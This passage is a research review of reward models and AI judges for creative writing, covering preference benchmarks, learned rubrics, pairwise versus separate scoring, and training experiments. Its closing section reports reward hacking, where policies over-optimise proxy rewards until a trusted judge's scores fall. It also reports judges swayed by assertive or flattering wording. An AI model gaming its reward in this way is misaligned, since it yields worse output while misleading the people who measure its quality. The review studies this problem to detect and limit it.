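A judge can do well on many preference tests by noticing errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that shortcut in *Beyond Correctness*. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a program discarded about 15% of them for serious errors in grammar, facts or following the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then used a rubric to score texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (original and publishable). A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

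The control for length seems loose. Among the English pairs, the lengths of the preferred texts have a standard deviation of about 1,800, compared with about 590 for the rejected ones. These figures would be similar if the two texts in every pair were about equally long.

The "preferences" are also differences between scores that annotators gave to individual texts. LitBench's upvotes go to individual stories too, so neither dataset records people choosing between two texts. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings often don't match choices, so a judge's accuracy might change if people compared the same texts directly.

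| Type of judge | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in either language |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Fourteen prompted language models | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Three reward models that reason before judging | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues compare the 52.7% with 81.8% and conclude that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning. But 81.8% is one model's result in English, while 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages. The reasoning models average 64.6%. The 81.8% is also doubtful, because *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. Its result for another of the reasoning models is within a point of the original, so a general difference in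 method probably doesn't explain the lower score.

The 52.7% figure is also questionable because one of the four standard models behind it is AceMath, which Nvidia built to judge mathematics. AceMath's English results are identical to those of a much larger model from a different developer in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

Reasoning didn't reliably help elsewhere either. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the prompted models. On LitBench, training a model to write explanations like GPT-4.1's before choosing lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

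An average near 50% can also include judges that do worse than chance. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too low to be bad luck, so it must have tended to prefer something that the annotators marked down. Training on such a judge's choices would make the writing worse, according to the formula from Motwani and colleagues.

The same model can do well on one dataset and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. People wrote the LitBench stories, while language models wrote all the texts in WritingPreferenceBench. AI judges may favor the polished, predictable style that the annotators were told to mark down, but neither study tests this.

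### Why results vary so much between genres

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted people's choices for 80% of the English poetry pairs and 35% of the English script pairs. Ying and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the models rely on superficial rules for each genre.

Some of the variation comes from small samples. The percentages are consistent with 25 pairs of English poems, 23 pairs of English scripts and only 11 pairs of Chinese poems. A judge that guessed on 11 pairs would often score between 35% and 65%. The paper's widest range, from 18.2% to 81.8%, is between two reward models on the Chinese poems, one of which got two pairs right and the other nine.

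Chance is a less likely explanation for the low scores on the English scripts. Thirteen of the 14 prompted models scored below 50%, with an average of 32%. On the English poems, none scored below 50%, and the average was 65%. The models seem to have similar preferences in scripts, which differ from the annotators'. But they all judged the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have produced much of this pattern.

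### Writing criteria to explain a known choice

Researchers can also use preference data to write rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model a prompt, the response people chose and the one they rejected, and ask it for criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are "hard rules" that the prompt states, and others are "principles" about quality. In one example, the task is to negate "I was delighted to hear from you". People chose "I was not delighted to hear from you" over "I did not hear from you". The resulting rubric requires a negative sentence and adds principles about keeping the original's intent and grammatical structure.

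The researchers then ask the model to judge the pair again using the rubric, and they keep the rubric only if the model makes the known choice. They train two models on the rubrics they keep. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses that rubric to choose between two responses.

Xu and colleagues go further with Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge by reinforcement learning in two alternating stages. First, the rubric writer stays fixed while the judge earns a reward for each choice that matches the known preference. Then the judge stays fixed while the rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred text. Nobody checks whether the rubric's criteria are sensible.

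Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, although its training pairs covered general tasks. The OpenRubrics judge scored 60.3%. Xu and colleagues report that Rubric-ARM was the best of the methods they compared, but they left out Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%) and Doubao 1.5 Pro (68.7%), two prompted models that scored higher in the benchmark's original tests without a learned rubric. Rubric-ARM's result is still respectable because it is much smaller than a typical commercial model, with 8 billion parameters in each of its two parts.

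Its 80% accuracy on poetry comes from only 25 pairs, of which it judged 20 correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. Two other judges did about as well. The OpenRubrics judge got 19 right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20 with no learned rubric.

### When a rubric misleads the judge

A rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be without one. In *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026), two small models wrote rubrics for 300 difficult pairs of chatbot responses, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics. Each small model then judged the pairs using rubrics of different quality.

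| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu 3 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, so a "good" rubric was partly one that favored the known answer. A developer couldn't select rubrics this way for new drafts. The random rubrics better show how much a model gains from writing its own criteria, and they hardly changed accuracy.

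The researchers' method, C2, trains on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones. For each pair with a known choice, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how far each one moves the judge towards or away from that choice. They then use the most helpful and most misleading rubrics to train the rubric writer, through DPO, to write more like the helpful ones. They also train the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge labels it misleading, it decides without the rubric.

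With C2, poor rubrics reduced the Qwen3 judge's accuracy much less. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Kawabata and Sugawara mention creative writing as a field where criteria are implicit, but they didn't test C2 on it. Recognising a bad rubric may be harder for a poem than for a factual question, because "uses vivid imagery" is a reasonable criterion for most poems but a bad one for some.

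### Whether a criterion is the reason for a choice

All these methods select criteria that predict people's choices, but those criteria may not be the reasons for the choices. In LitBench, sustained first-person narration counted against a story more heavily than any other listed feature. Readers may dislike it, or less experienced writers may use it more often. A reward model could predict upvotes equally well in either case. But if the second explanation is right, training a policy to avoid the first person wouldn't improve its stories.

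*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as finding the "causal" factors behind preferences. A language model analyses the chosen and rejected responses separately, quoting passages as evidence, and then writes a short rubric from the differences. As in OpenRubrics, the method keeps a rubric if a judge using it picks the response that was originally chosen. The quotations make the criteria easier to check, but this filter tests only whether a rubric predicts the choice, not whether its criteria caused it.

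The same paper has evidence that predictive accuracy is a weak test of a rubric. When the researchers randomly deleted one or two criteria from each rubric in an existing dataset and retrained the judge, its accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%. They conclude that many criteria are redundant. The judge may also have reached its verdicts largely without the rubric, as Sadler's university teachers sometimes did. If so, the remaining criteria would also explain little about those verdicts.

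A better way to test a reason for people's choices is to change one quality of a text, such as by replacing a poem's stock images with fresh ones, and see whether the choices change. None of these rubric methods includes such a test with people.

### Judging one text or comparing two

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that compare ways of judging while keeping the criteria the same. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics and a small Gemini model applied them. Across ten tests of general chatbot responses, average accuracy was 71.3% when the judge saw both responses together and 42.1% when it scored each one alone. Comparing responses without a rubric gave 64.9%, so the rubric helped on these tests, but seeing both responses helped more.

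The 42.1% is below chance probably because ties count as misses, and yes/no criteria produce many ties. Jiang and colleagues reduce ties by using the judge's confidence. If the judge gives a 95% probability that one draft meets a criterion and 60% that another does, a plain yes/no verdict gives both drafts a score of 1. Subtracting the probability of "no" from that of "yes" gives 0.9 and 0.2 instead.

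Comparing two texts can make a judge easier to mislead than scoring each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They recorded which of two chatbot responses a judge preferred, then had another model add a "distractor" to the losing response by making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing the responses and about 9% when scoring them separately.

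A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely reverse its preference, so the 9% alone doesn't show better judgement. A second experiment addresses this with formatting instructions that a program can check. When one response broke some instructions but sounded assertive, separate scores identified the better response about as often as before, while comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the response had broken only one or two instructions. When both responses followed every instruction, separate scores tied at least 85% of the time, but the judges declared a tie in at most 7% of comparisons.

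Comparing two texts seems to make a judge more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they matter. This helps the judge choose between good drafts that would otherwise tie, but it misleads the judge when the only difference is that one draft sounds more confident. These cases are harder to tell apart in creative writing, because an assertive tone is irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs but could be what makes a dramatic monologue work. The 35% and 9% figures therefore can't show how often comparison would mislead a judge of poems.

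Even the order of the texts can affect a judge's choice. Xu and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter judge scored 30% on a test of instruction following with the responses in one order and 76% with the order reversed. The score of Rubric-ARM, which was trained with responses in random order, changed by one point.

### What accuracy on fixed pairs can't show

In training, a reward model has to rank drafts written by the same policy, and these may be much more alike than two Reddit stories. Accuracy also depends only on which text scores higher, while the policy learns from the size of the difference. Suppose one reward model scores three drafts 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking them correctly, and another scores the same drafts 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, reversing the best two. The first model is more accurate, but its rewards barely separate the drafts.

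Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely outputs similar rewards. The minimum training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those rewards, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. Because the variance depends on what a policy tends to write, the same reward model may separate one policy's drafts well and another's hardly at all. A single accuracy figure therefore can't identify the best reward model for every policy.

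Experiments on general tasks also show that a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the performance of the policy it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5% on its benchmark. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the highest-scoring policy.

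Neither LitBench nor WritingPreferenceBench contains texts from a policy trained on rewards from the judge being tested. A judge could score well on both and still overrate such texts.

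## Training experiments that compare the two signals

The most direct way to compare two kinds of reward is to train one copy of a model with each and see which copy writes better. Few researchers have done this for fiction. The most informative experiment is Rubric Curriculum RL (Motwani et al., ICML 2026), which varies the use of comparisons independently of how the rubric is applied.

### Adding one criterion at a time

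The policy is Qwen3-4B, a small open model already trained to follow instructions. It trains on 200 story prompts, which it wrote after analysing existing short stories. A frozen copy of the same model is the judge.

This can only work if the model is better at recognising a good story than at writing one. Before training, Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the model write several drafts, compare every pair and pick a winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the winners to single drafts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

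At each training step, the policy writes eight drafts for a prompt. Each draft's reward is a weighted average of its win rates on the criteria in use. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion has half the weight and the older ones share the other half equally. From step 300, for example, narrative tension has a weight of 1/2 and the three earlier criteria have 1/6 each. A draft that wins 5/7 of its comparisons on tension and 3/7, 2/7 and 4/7 on the others gets:

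reward = 1/2 × 5/7 + 1/6 × (3/7 + 2/7 + 4/7) = 0.57

In the last 100 steps, originality has half the weight and each of the other 12 criteria has about 4%.

The researchers set the curriculum to change criteria after 100 steps, based on a test in which they trained models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this pattern when a reward leaves out things readers value.

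### Comparisons helped more than the curriculum

To separate the effects of the method's two parts, Motwani and colleagues also trained models with only one of them, or with neither. The absolute versions score each draft against the rubric, as in Rubrics as Rewards.

The table shows the results on three sets of writing prompts, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. FictionBench compares each trained model's stories with those of the untrained one. Creative Writing v3 gives a rubric score as well as comparisons. LechMazur scores stories on 18 questions, ten of them about how well the story incorporates required elements such as a given object or setting.

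| Training reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing win rate | Creative Writing Elo | Creative Writing rubric score | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1000 | 45.4 | 77.0 |
| Absolute scores, whole rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1210 | 48.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, whole rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1195 | 47.6 | 82.0 |
| Absolute scores, curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1357 | 49.8 | 79.6 |
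| Comparisons, curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1577 | 50.1 | 80.9 |

On FictionBench, switching from absolute scores to comparisons added 12.1 percentage points when training used the whole rubric and 18.2 when it used the curriculum. The curriculum added 4.3 points when training used comparisons but lost 1.8 when it used absolute scores. Most of the improvement over the absolute rubric therefore came from comparing drafts.

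One FictionBench evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories from 20 prompts. GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, which reduces noise from the judge but not the uncertainty from having so few stories. The margin of error on a single win rate could be as large as 14 points, so the curriculum's effect may be due to chance. The gap between the absolute rubric and the full method is better supported, because it also appears in averages over five random seeds. The researchers also tried nine learning rates for the absolute rubric and kept the best, which favours that baseline.

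The results differ in the Elo ratings, which also depend on other opponents and on how clearly each story wins. By that measure, the curriculum helped even with absolute scores, and comparisons without the curriculum did no better than the absolute rubric. The ratings are hard to interpret, because the full method's 577-point lead over the starting model would normally mean winning about 97% of comparisons with it, but the full method won 69%.

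The order of the criteria does not seem to matter, since three random orders had FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. The lowest of these runs has the same FictionBench and LechMazur results as the main run, which may be a copying error. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the win rate to 50.5%, so the gains seem to depend on letting the policy move further than that penalty allows.

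The curriculum has a clearer effect on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When entropy falls, drafts tend to become more alike and GRPO has less to learn from. The full method kept 93% of its starting entropy, while the absolute rubric kept 73%. Training on comparisons without the curriculum lowered entropy to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps. The full method's stories repeated phrases less than the starting model's, while the absolute rubric's repeated them more. However, entropy doesn't measure variety of plot or character, so a model with high entropy can still tell much the same story each time in different words.

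### Why health questions gave a different result

Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment on HealthBench with 13 general criteria for medical answers, such as factual correctness and mentioning side effects. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The "consensus" questions use only criteria that several medical professionals validated.

| Training reward | All questions | Consensus questions |
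|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, whole rubric | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Absolute scores, separate rubric for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Absolute scores, curriculum | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Comparisons, curriculum | +14.6% | +25.4% |

On medical tasks, the curriculum accounted for most of the improvement and comparisons added little. The researchers attribute this to medical criteria being easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but whether a plot is clear is harder to assess without another story to compare it with.

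The small benefit from comparisons on HealthBench could be because medicine is easier to judge than fiction, or because of how HealthBench scores answers. HealthBench scores each answer against a list of criteria, while FictionBench compares two stories. Comparisons also added little to the rubric score for fiction on Creative Writing v3, where the full method got 50.1 and the absolute curriculum got 49.8.

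### Changing only how the judge sees the drafts

*MatrixReward* better isolates the effect of comparisons. Its usual version, the one from the butterfly poems, compares every pair of drafts on each criterion and turns the win rates into rewards with a distance formula. In an alternative version, the judge scores each draft separately on each criterion, and those scores are turned into rewards in the same way. Both versions use the same model (Qwen3-8B), criteria, judge and number of training steps.

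The version with comparisons averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks, compared with 57.86 for the version with separate scores. The next table adds an ordinary GRPO baseline, in which the judge gives each draft one overall score.

| Benchmark | How it judges responses | Comparisons | Separate scores, same method | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Against another model's response | 85.35 | 72.33 | 63.85 |
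| Arena-Hard v2 | Against another model's response | 41.23 | 36.91 | 33.08 |
| WildBench | Has versions of both kinds | 61.83 | 60.40 | 60.16 |
| WritingBench | One at a time, against criteria | 63.66 | 61.81 | 61.98 |
| Average | | 63.02 | 57.86 | 54.77 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 63% of the difference between the two versions. On WritingBench, the only benchmark devoted to writing, the comparison version scores less than two points higher. WritingBench also includes business, legal and academic documents, and the training prompts were general chatbot requests, so none of these figures measures fiction writing specifically.

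How a method combines its comparisons also affects its score. When the researchers replaced their distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, which is closer to what Motwani and colleagues use, the overall average fell from 63.02 to 59.83. A simpler method, which asks the judge for one overall choice per pair with the rubric in view, scored 61.79, between the two.

Judging each criterion in a separate request had only a small benefit. Asking for all the verdicts on a pair at once lowered the average by 0.79 points, to 62.23, and gave the judge about a quarter as much text to process. The formal argument that an overall verdict dilutes the information about each criterion had suggested a larger benefit. But the judge still gives a verdict on every criterion when asked for them all at once, which avoids much of that dilution.

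Comparisons also give the method more judgements. In a group of eight, each draft takes part in seven comparisons per criterion, but gets only one score per criterion when scored separately. Over all of training, the judge processed about 2 billion tokens for the full method and 0.07 billion for one of the best absolute baselines. Benton and Gallacher's study of school essays found that the apparent advantage of comparisons came from collecting more judgements, not from seeing two essays side by side. Neither of these training experiments rules out the same explanation, because neither gave the absolute version an equal number of judgements. A fair control would also have to vary the judge or the wording of the question, since repeating the same question adds little.

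### Whether the test favours the signal it resembles

In both papers, models trained on comparisons are far ahead on tests that compare responses, but only slightly ahead on tests that score them against criteria. In Motwani's experiment, the full method led the absolute rubric by 16.4 points on FictionBench but by 1.6 on the Creative Writing rubric score (50.1 against 48.5). In *MatrixReward*, the lead over ordinary GRPO was 21.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 on WritingBench (63.66 against 61.98).

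On AlpacaEval 2, every method in *MatrixReward* that was trained on comparisons beat every method trained on separate scores. But on WritingBench, three of the four other comparison methods scored lower than ordinary GRPO, and one method based on separate scores reached 62.53, about a point below *MatrixReward*. The researchers also trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on which *MatrixReward* beat ordinary GRPO by 33 points on AlpacaEval 2 and four on WritingBench.

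Percentage points of win rate and points on a rubric scale are different units. If a judge scores nearly all stories between 45 and 55, a consistent two-point improvement could win a large majority of comparisons. The small leads on rubric tests may therefore understate real improvements.

If rubrics and pairwise comparisons differ only in sensitivity, they should rank models in the same order. Creative Writing v3 allows a check, because three AI judges each evaluated the same models with both methods.

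| Judge | Win rate, absolute rubric | Win rate, full method | Change in rubric score, absolute rubric | Change in rubric score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% | +3.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.7% | 59.2% | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% | +3.8 | +6.9 |

With GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek as judge, the full method came out ahead on both win rate and rubric score. With Claude as judge, its stories beat the starting model's in 59.2% of comparisons but had a slightly lower average score. GPT-5.2's results were also mixed for the model trained on comparisons without the curriculum, which had a higher win rate than the model trained with the absolute rubric (68.2% against 61.1%) but a lower rubric score (47.6 against 48.5). These score differences are under one point and could be noise. The model trained on comparisons without the curriculum had the highest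 score of all on LechMazur, which also scores by criteria.

A test could plausibly favour models trained in the same format. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone sways AI judges much more when they compare two responses than when they score each alone. A model rewarded for winning comparisons could learn features like this, which would then help it in any test that uses comparisons. This is a particular concern for *MatrixReward*, because the judge used to train the model also judged all four benchmarks. Motwani and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, which removes the effect of one judge's particular preferences but not of preferences that AI judges share.

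Their human study addresses part of this worry. Three professionals with experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the fully trained model and one by the starting model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, close to the 73.9% from GPT-5.2 on FictionBench. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They showed no sign of simply choosing the longer story.

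So training produced stories that people, and not just AI judges, like better. But the annotators never saw stories from the model trained on absolute scores, so the evidence that comparisons trained a better writer than the absolute rubric did comes entirely from AI judges. The annotators also judged stories by comparing them, so the study can't show whether people reading the stories one at a time would notice as large an improvement.

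### Comparing each draft with just one other

Comparing all pairs takes many more comparisons as groups grow. *Writing-Zero*, by Jia and colleagues, introduced a method that picks one of the policy's own drafts at random as a reference and compares the others with it, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28. The judge's general standards include following instructions, usefulness and relevance.

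This method gives coarser rewards. A draft that beats the reference gets 1, whether it is the best of the group or only slightly better than the reference, and a draft that loses gets −1. If the reference is the best draft, the other seven all get −1 and the update can't distinguish between them.

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each draft its own randomly chosen opponent. The reward is 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. A draft that would beat a share *w* of the others gets 4*w* − 2 on average, so the reward is a noisy measure of its win rate. Before choosing a winner, the judge writes criteria for the request, such as emotional resonance, conciseness and cultural appropriateness for a wedding blessing. The judge was trained on Reddit users' preferences in LitBench and about 6,000 examples of Chinese greetings.

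The rewards also include penalties for length and structure. A long piece loses 5 points if the model doesn't plan it first, and a short piece loses 5 if it does. These penalties can outweigh the judge's verdict, since a long story that wins without a plan gets 2 − 5 = −3, while one that loses with a plan gets −2.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4 overall, and from 73.7 to 80.8 on the literature and art prompts. On the greetings, the share of responses rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. But Wei and colleagues compare the trained models only with the same models before training and with other companies' models. They report no version trained on absolute scores and none trained without the penalties, so it is unclear how much training on comparisons contributed to the gains. AI judges did all the reported scoring of the trained models.

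### Training on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing human preferences. Professional screenwriters chose between stories in more than 4,000 pairs, and the researchers added pairs on which several AI judges agreed. They used this data to train a reward model that writes an analysis of two stories, covering qualities such as coherence and originality, before picking one. For comparison, they trained a standard Bradley–Terry model.

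On 500 new pairs, the reasoning model matched screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 54.1%. The researchers then used each to train a large story-writing model, with the same optimisation method and reward adjustments. They converted the reasoning model's rewards using random reference drafts, as in *Writing-Zero*. People preferred the stories from the story-writing model trained with the reasoning model 62.7% of the time.

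The experiment by Li and colleagues is one of the few in which people compared stories from two trained models that differed only in their reward model. However, the reward models differ in several ways. One compares stories, considers explicit qualities and reasons in writing, while the other, a Bradley–Terry model, does none of these. The Bradley–Terry model was also barely better than guessing, so almost any competent judge should have trained a better writer. On LitBench, with about ten times as many human choices, the two kinds of reward model were equally accurate. The experiment is good evidence that a more accurate reward model can lead to stories people prefer, but weak evidence that comparing stories works better than scoring them separately.

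People also compared the final model's stories for 300 prompts with those of other models. They preferred the final model's story to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of cases and Gemini's in 25.4%, with ties in the rest, even though Gemini was one of the models used to create the training data. The final model had extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, which may account for some of its lead.

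### Showing the rubric to the writer

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, add the rubric to the prompt, so the model can read the criteria before it writes.

To build each rubric, a language model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merges them into five to eight, and then describes several levels of performance for each. The researchers call these "mined" rubrics and compare them with rubrics that the same model writes in a single attempt. An AI judge scores each draft on every criterion, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible.

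In the experiment, the model first learns to imitate example answers, selected by scoring five candidates against the rubric, and then trains with reinforcement learning. The table gives WritingBench scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | All prompts | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without a rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, single-attempt rubric | 0.719 | 0.65 |
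| Imitation and reinforcement learning, single-attempt rubric | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, mined rubric | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, mined rubric | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Training with mined rubrics scored 0.097 higher than training with single-attempt ones, both after imitation alone and after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 0.047 in both cases, though on the literature and art prompts it added more with the single-attempt rubrics. The better rubrics seem to have helped by guiding the writer and selecting better examples to imitate, and there is no sign that they made a better reward. This fits Sibley's view that critics teach by pointing things out, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading the rubric from the effect of imitating the examples it selected.

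Four experts scored the final models' writing without knowing which model had produced it. Their average score rose from 0.546 before training to 0.708 after it for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The experts used the same criteria and scale as the AI judges, so this test is as similar to the training signal as FictionBench is to training on comparisons. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version on comparisons, and they reported no expert scores for the models trained with single-attempt rubrics.

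### Whose judgements the experiments test

The experiments differ in what they vary, and only some of them ask people about the result.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Who judged the trained writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Scores or comparisons, with or without a curriculum | Starting model, training prompts | AI judges; people compared only the full method with the starting model |
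| *MatrixReward* | Separate scores or comparisons | Starting model, criteria, judge, reward formula | The AI judge used in training |
| Wei and colleagues | Before or after training | Model size | AI judges |
| Li and colleagues | Bradley–Terry or reasoning reward model | Story-writing model, optimisation method | People |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single-attempt or mined rubrics | Starting model, training procedure | AI judges; experts scored only the final models and some rivals |

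In the two experiments that isolate comparisons, an AI judge provided all the scores and choices used in training. The experiments therefore test whether asking such a judge for a score or a choice produces a more useful reward, but not whether a model learns more from people's choices than from people's criteria. Motwani and colleagues used hand-written criteria but no human choices, and a language model wrote the criteria for *MatrixReward*. Li and colleagues used screenwriters' choices, but for both of their reward models.

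To compare human preferences with human rubrics, researchers could have the same writers spend equal time choosing between drafts and writing criteria, then train one copy of a model on the choices and another on the criteria. Other readers would need to judge the resulting stories both in pairs and one at a time, so that the test format didn't favor either copy.

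## Experiments on reward hacking

A policy's reward can keep rising after its texts have stopped improving. To detect this, researchers also score the texts with a more trusted judge that is not used in training. If the training reward rises while the trusted judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting weaknesses in the reward.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured reward hacking in reward models trained on preferences. Collecting enough human choices would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. As they optimised against the proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

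*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning, which has this form:

gain in gold score = d × (c − k ln d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's. The constants *c* and *k* depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks where ln d = c/k − 1 and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, beyond which the model is worse than before training. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and returns to zero when *d* reaches 7.4.

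The same curve fits DPO and similar methods. In the original experiment, a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help. Policies trained with the penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from that model as those trained without it, according to an online summary of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. The researchers also varied the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no clear law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use the curve to predict how many more choices between stories would postpone the peak by a given amount. And because a model supplied the gold scores, the curve doesn't show where human readers would place the peak.

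### Stories with a model as the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran a similar experiment on fiction. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each story it read, then scored the story from 0 to 100. An expert can't read every story in a training run, so the researchers tried to get good rewards from a cheaper judge, another copy of Qwen3-8B.

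For comparison, they first trained the policy directly on Opus's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scored stories and raised the average score by 39 points, which they treat as the maximum gain.

| How the cheaper judge learned | Share of the full gain | Approximate points gained | Use of expert feedback, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given Opus's grading instructions only | 8% | 3 | Only to check for over-optimisation |
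| Given rubrics distilled from Opus's critiques | Up to 35% | 14 | About 50 times less |
| Fine-tuned on a smaller set of critiques | About 80% | 31 | Up to 20 times less |
| Fine-tuned on a large set of critiques | 100% | 39 | 3 times less |

When the cheaper judge was given only the instructions, its scores correlated with Opus's, but the policy over-optimised them within a few hundred steps. The 8% is the gain just before Opus's scores began to fall.

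To write each rubric, a strong model compared Opus's and the cheaper judge's critiques of the same ten stories and looked for what the cheaper judge had missed. The researchers generated 20 rubrics this way and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with Opus. When Opus's scores fell during training, they collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics. These later rounds added little, because the stories soon got nearly full marks under the new rubrics too. Giving the judge complete sample critiques instead of a rubric made over-optimisation even faster.

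Training on some of the later rubrics made the stories worse, even though those rubrics still correlated with Opus's scores. This limits how useful the theoretical result is that a small update improves average quality whenever reward and quality are positively correlated. Real training takes many updates of ordinary size, and Ye and Benton suggest that stories can lose quality much more suddenly than they gain it, for example by becoming incoherent or far too long.

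Fine-tuning taught the judge to write critiques like Opus's before giving a score. A judge trained on the critiques without Opus's scores did as well as one trained on both. But a judge trained only on the scores failed within 200 steps in every round, even though it had as many examples as the best critique-trained judge. Training it on new scores restored its agreement with Opus each time, but the policy soon over-optimised against it again.

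This is good evidence that critiques can make a reward more robust, although the scores-only judge also differed in that it wrote nothing before scoring. Training on explanations made the LitBench judge less accurate, but GPT-4.1 wrote those explanations, not the readers who had made the choices. Opus's critiques led to its own scores, so the critiques were probably a better guide to the scores.

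Using a model, Opus, as the expert leaves a lot untested. The researchers instructed Opus to value logical coherence and technical skill and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophising. Human writers would disagree more, and might not be able to explain what they liked. A language model may also learn another model's critiques more easily than a poet's.

No people judged the stories. The 39-point gain was measured by Opus, which also gave the rewards, so some of the gain could itself be over-optimisation. Longer training made the policy's outputs lose their variety, so the researchers chose a stopping point by hand. They ran each method only once or twice. They also didn't test a judge trained on pairwise choices, and the failure of the scores-only judge doesn't show how one would have done.

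### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

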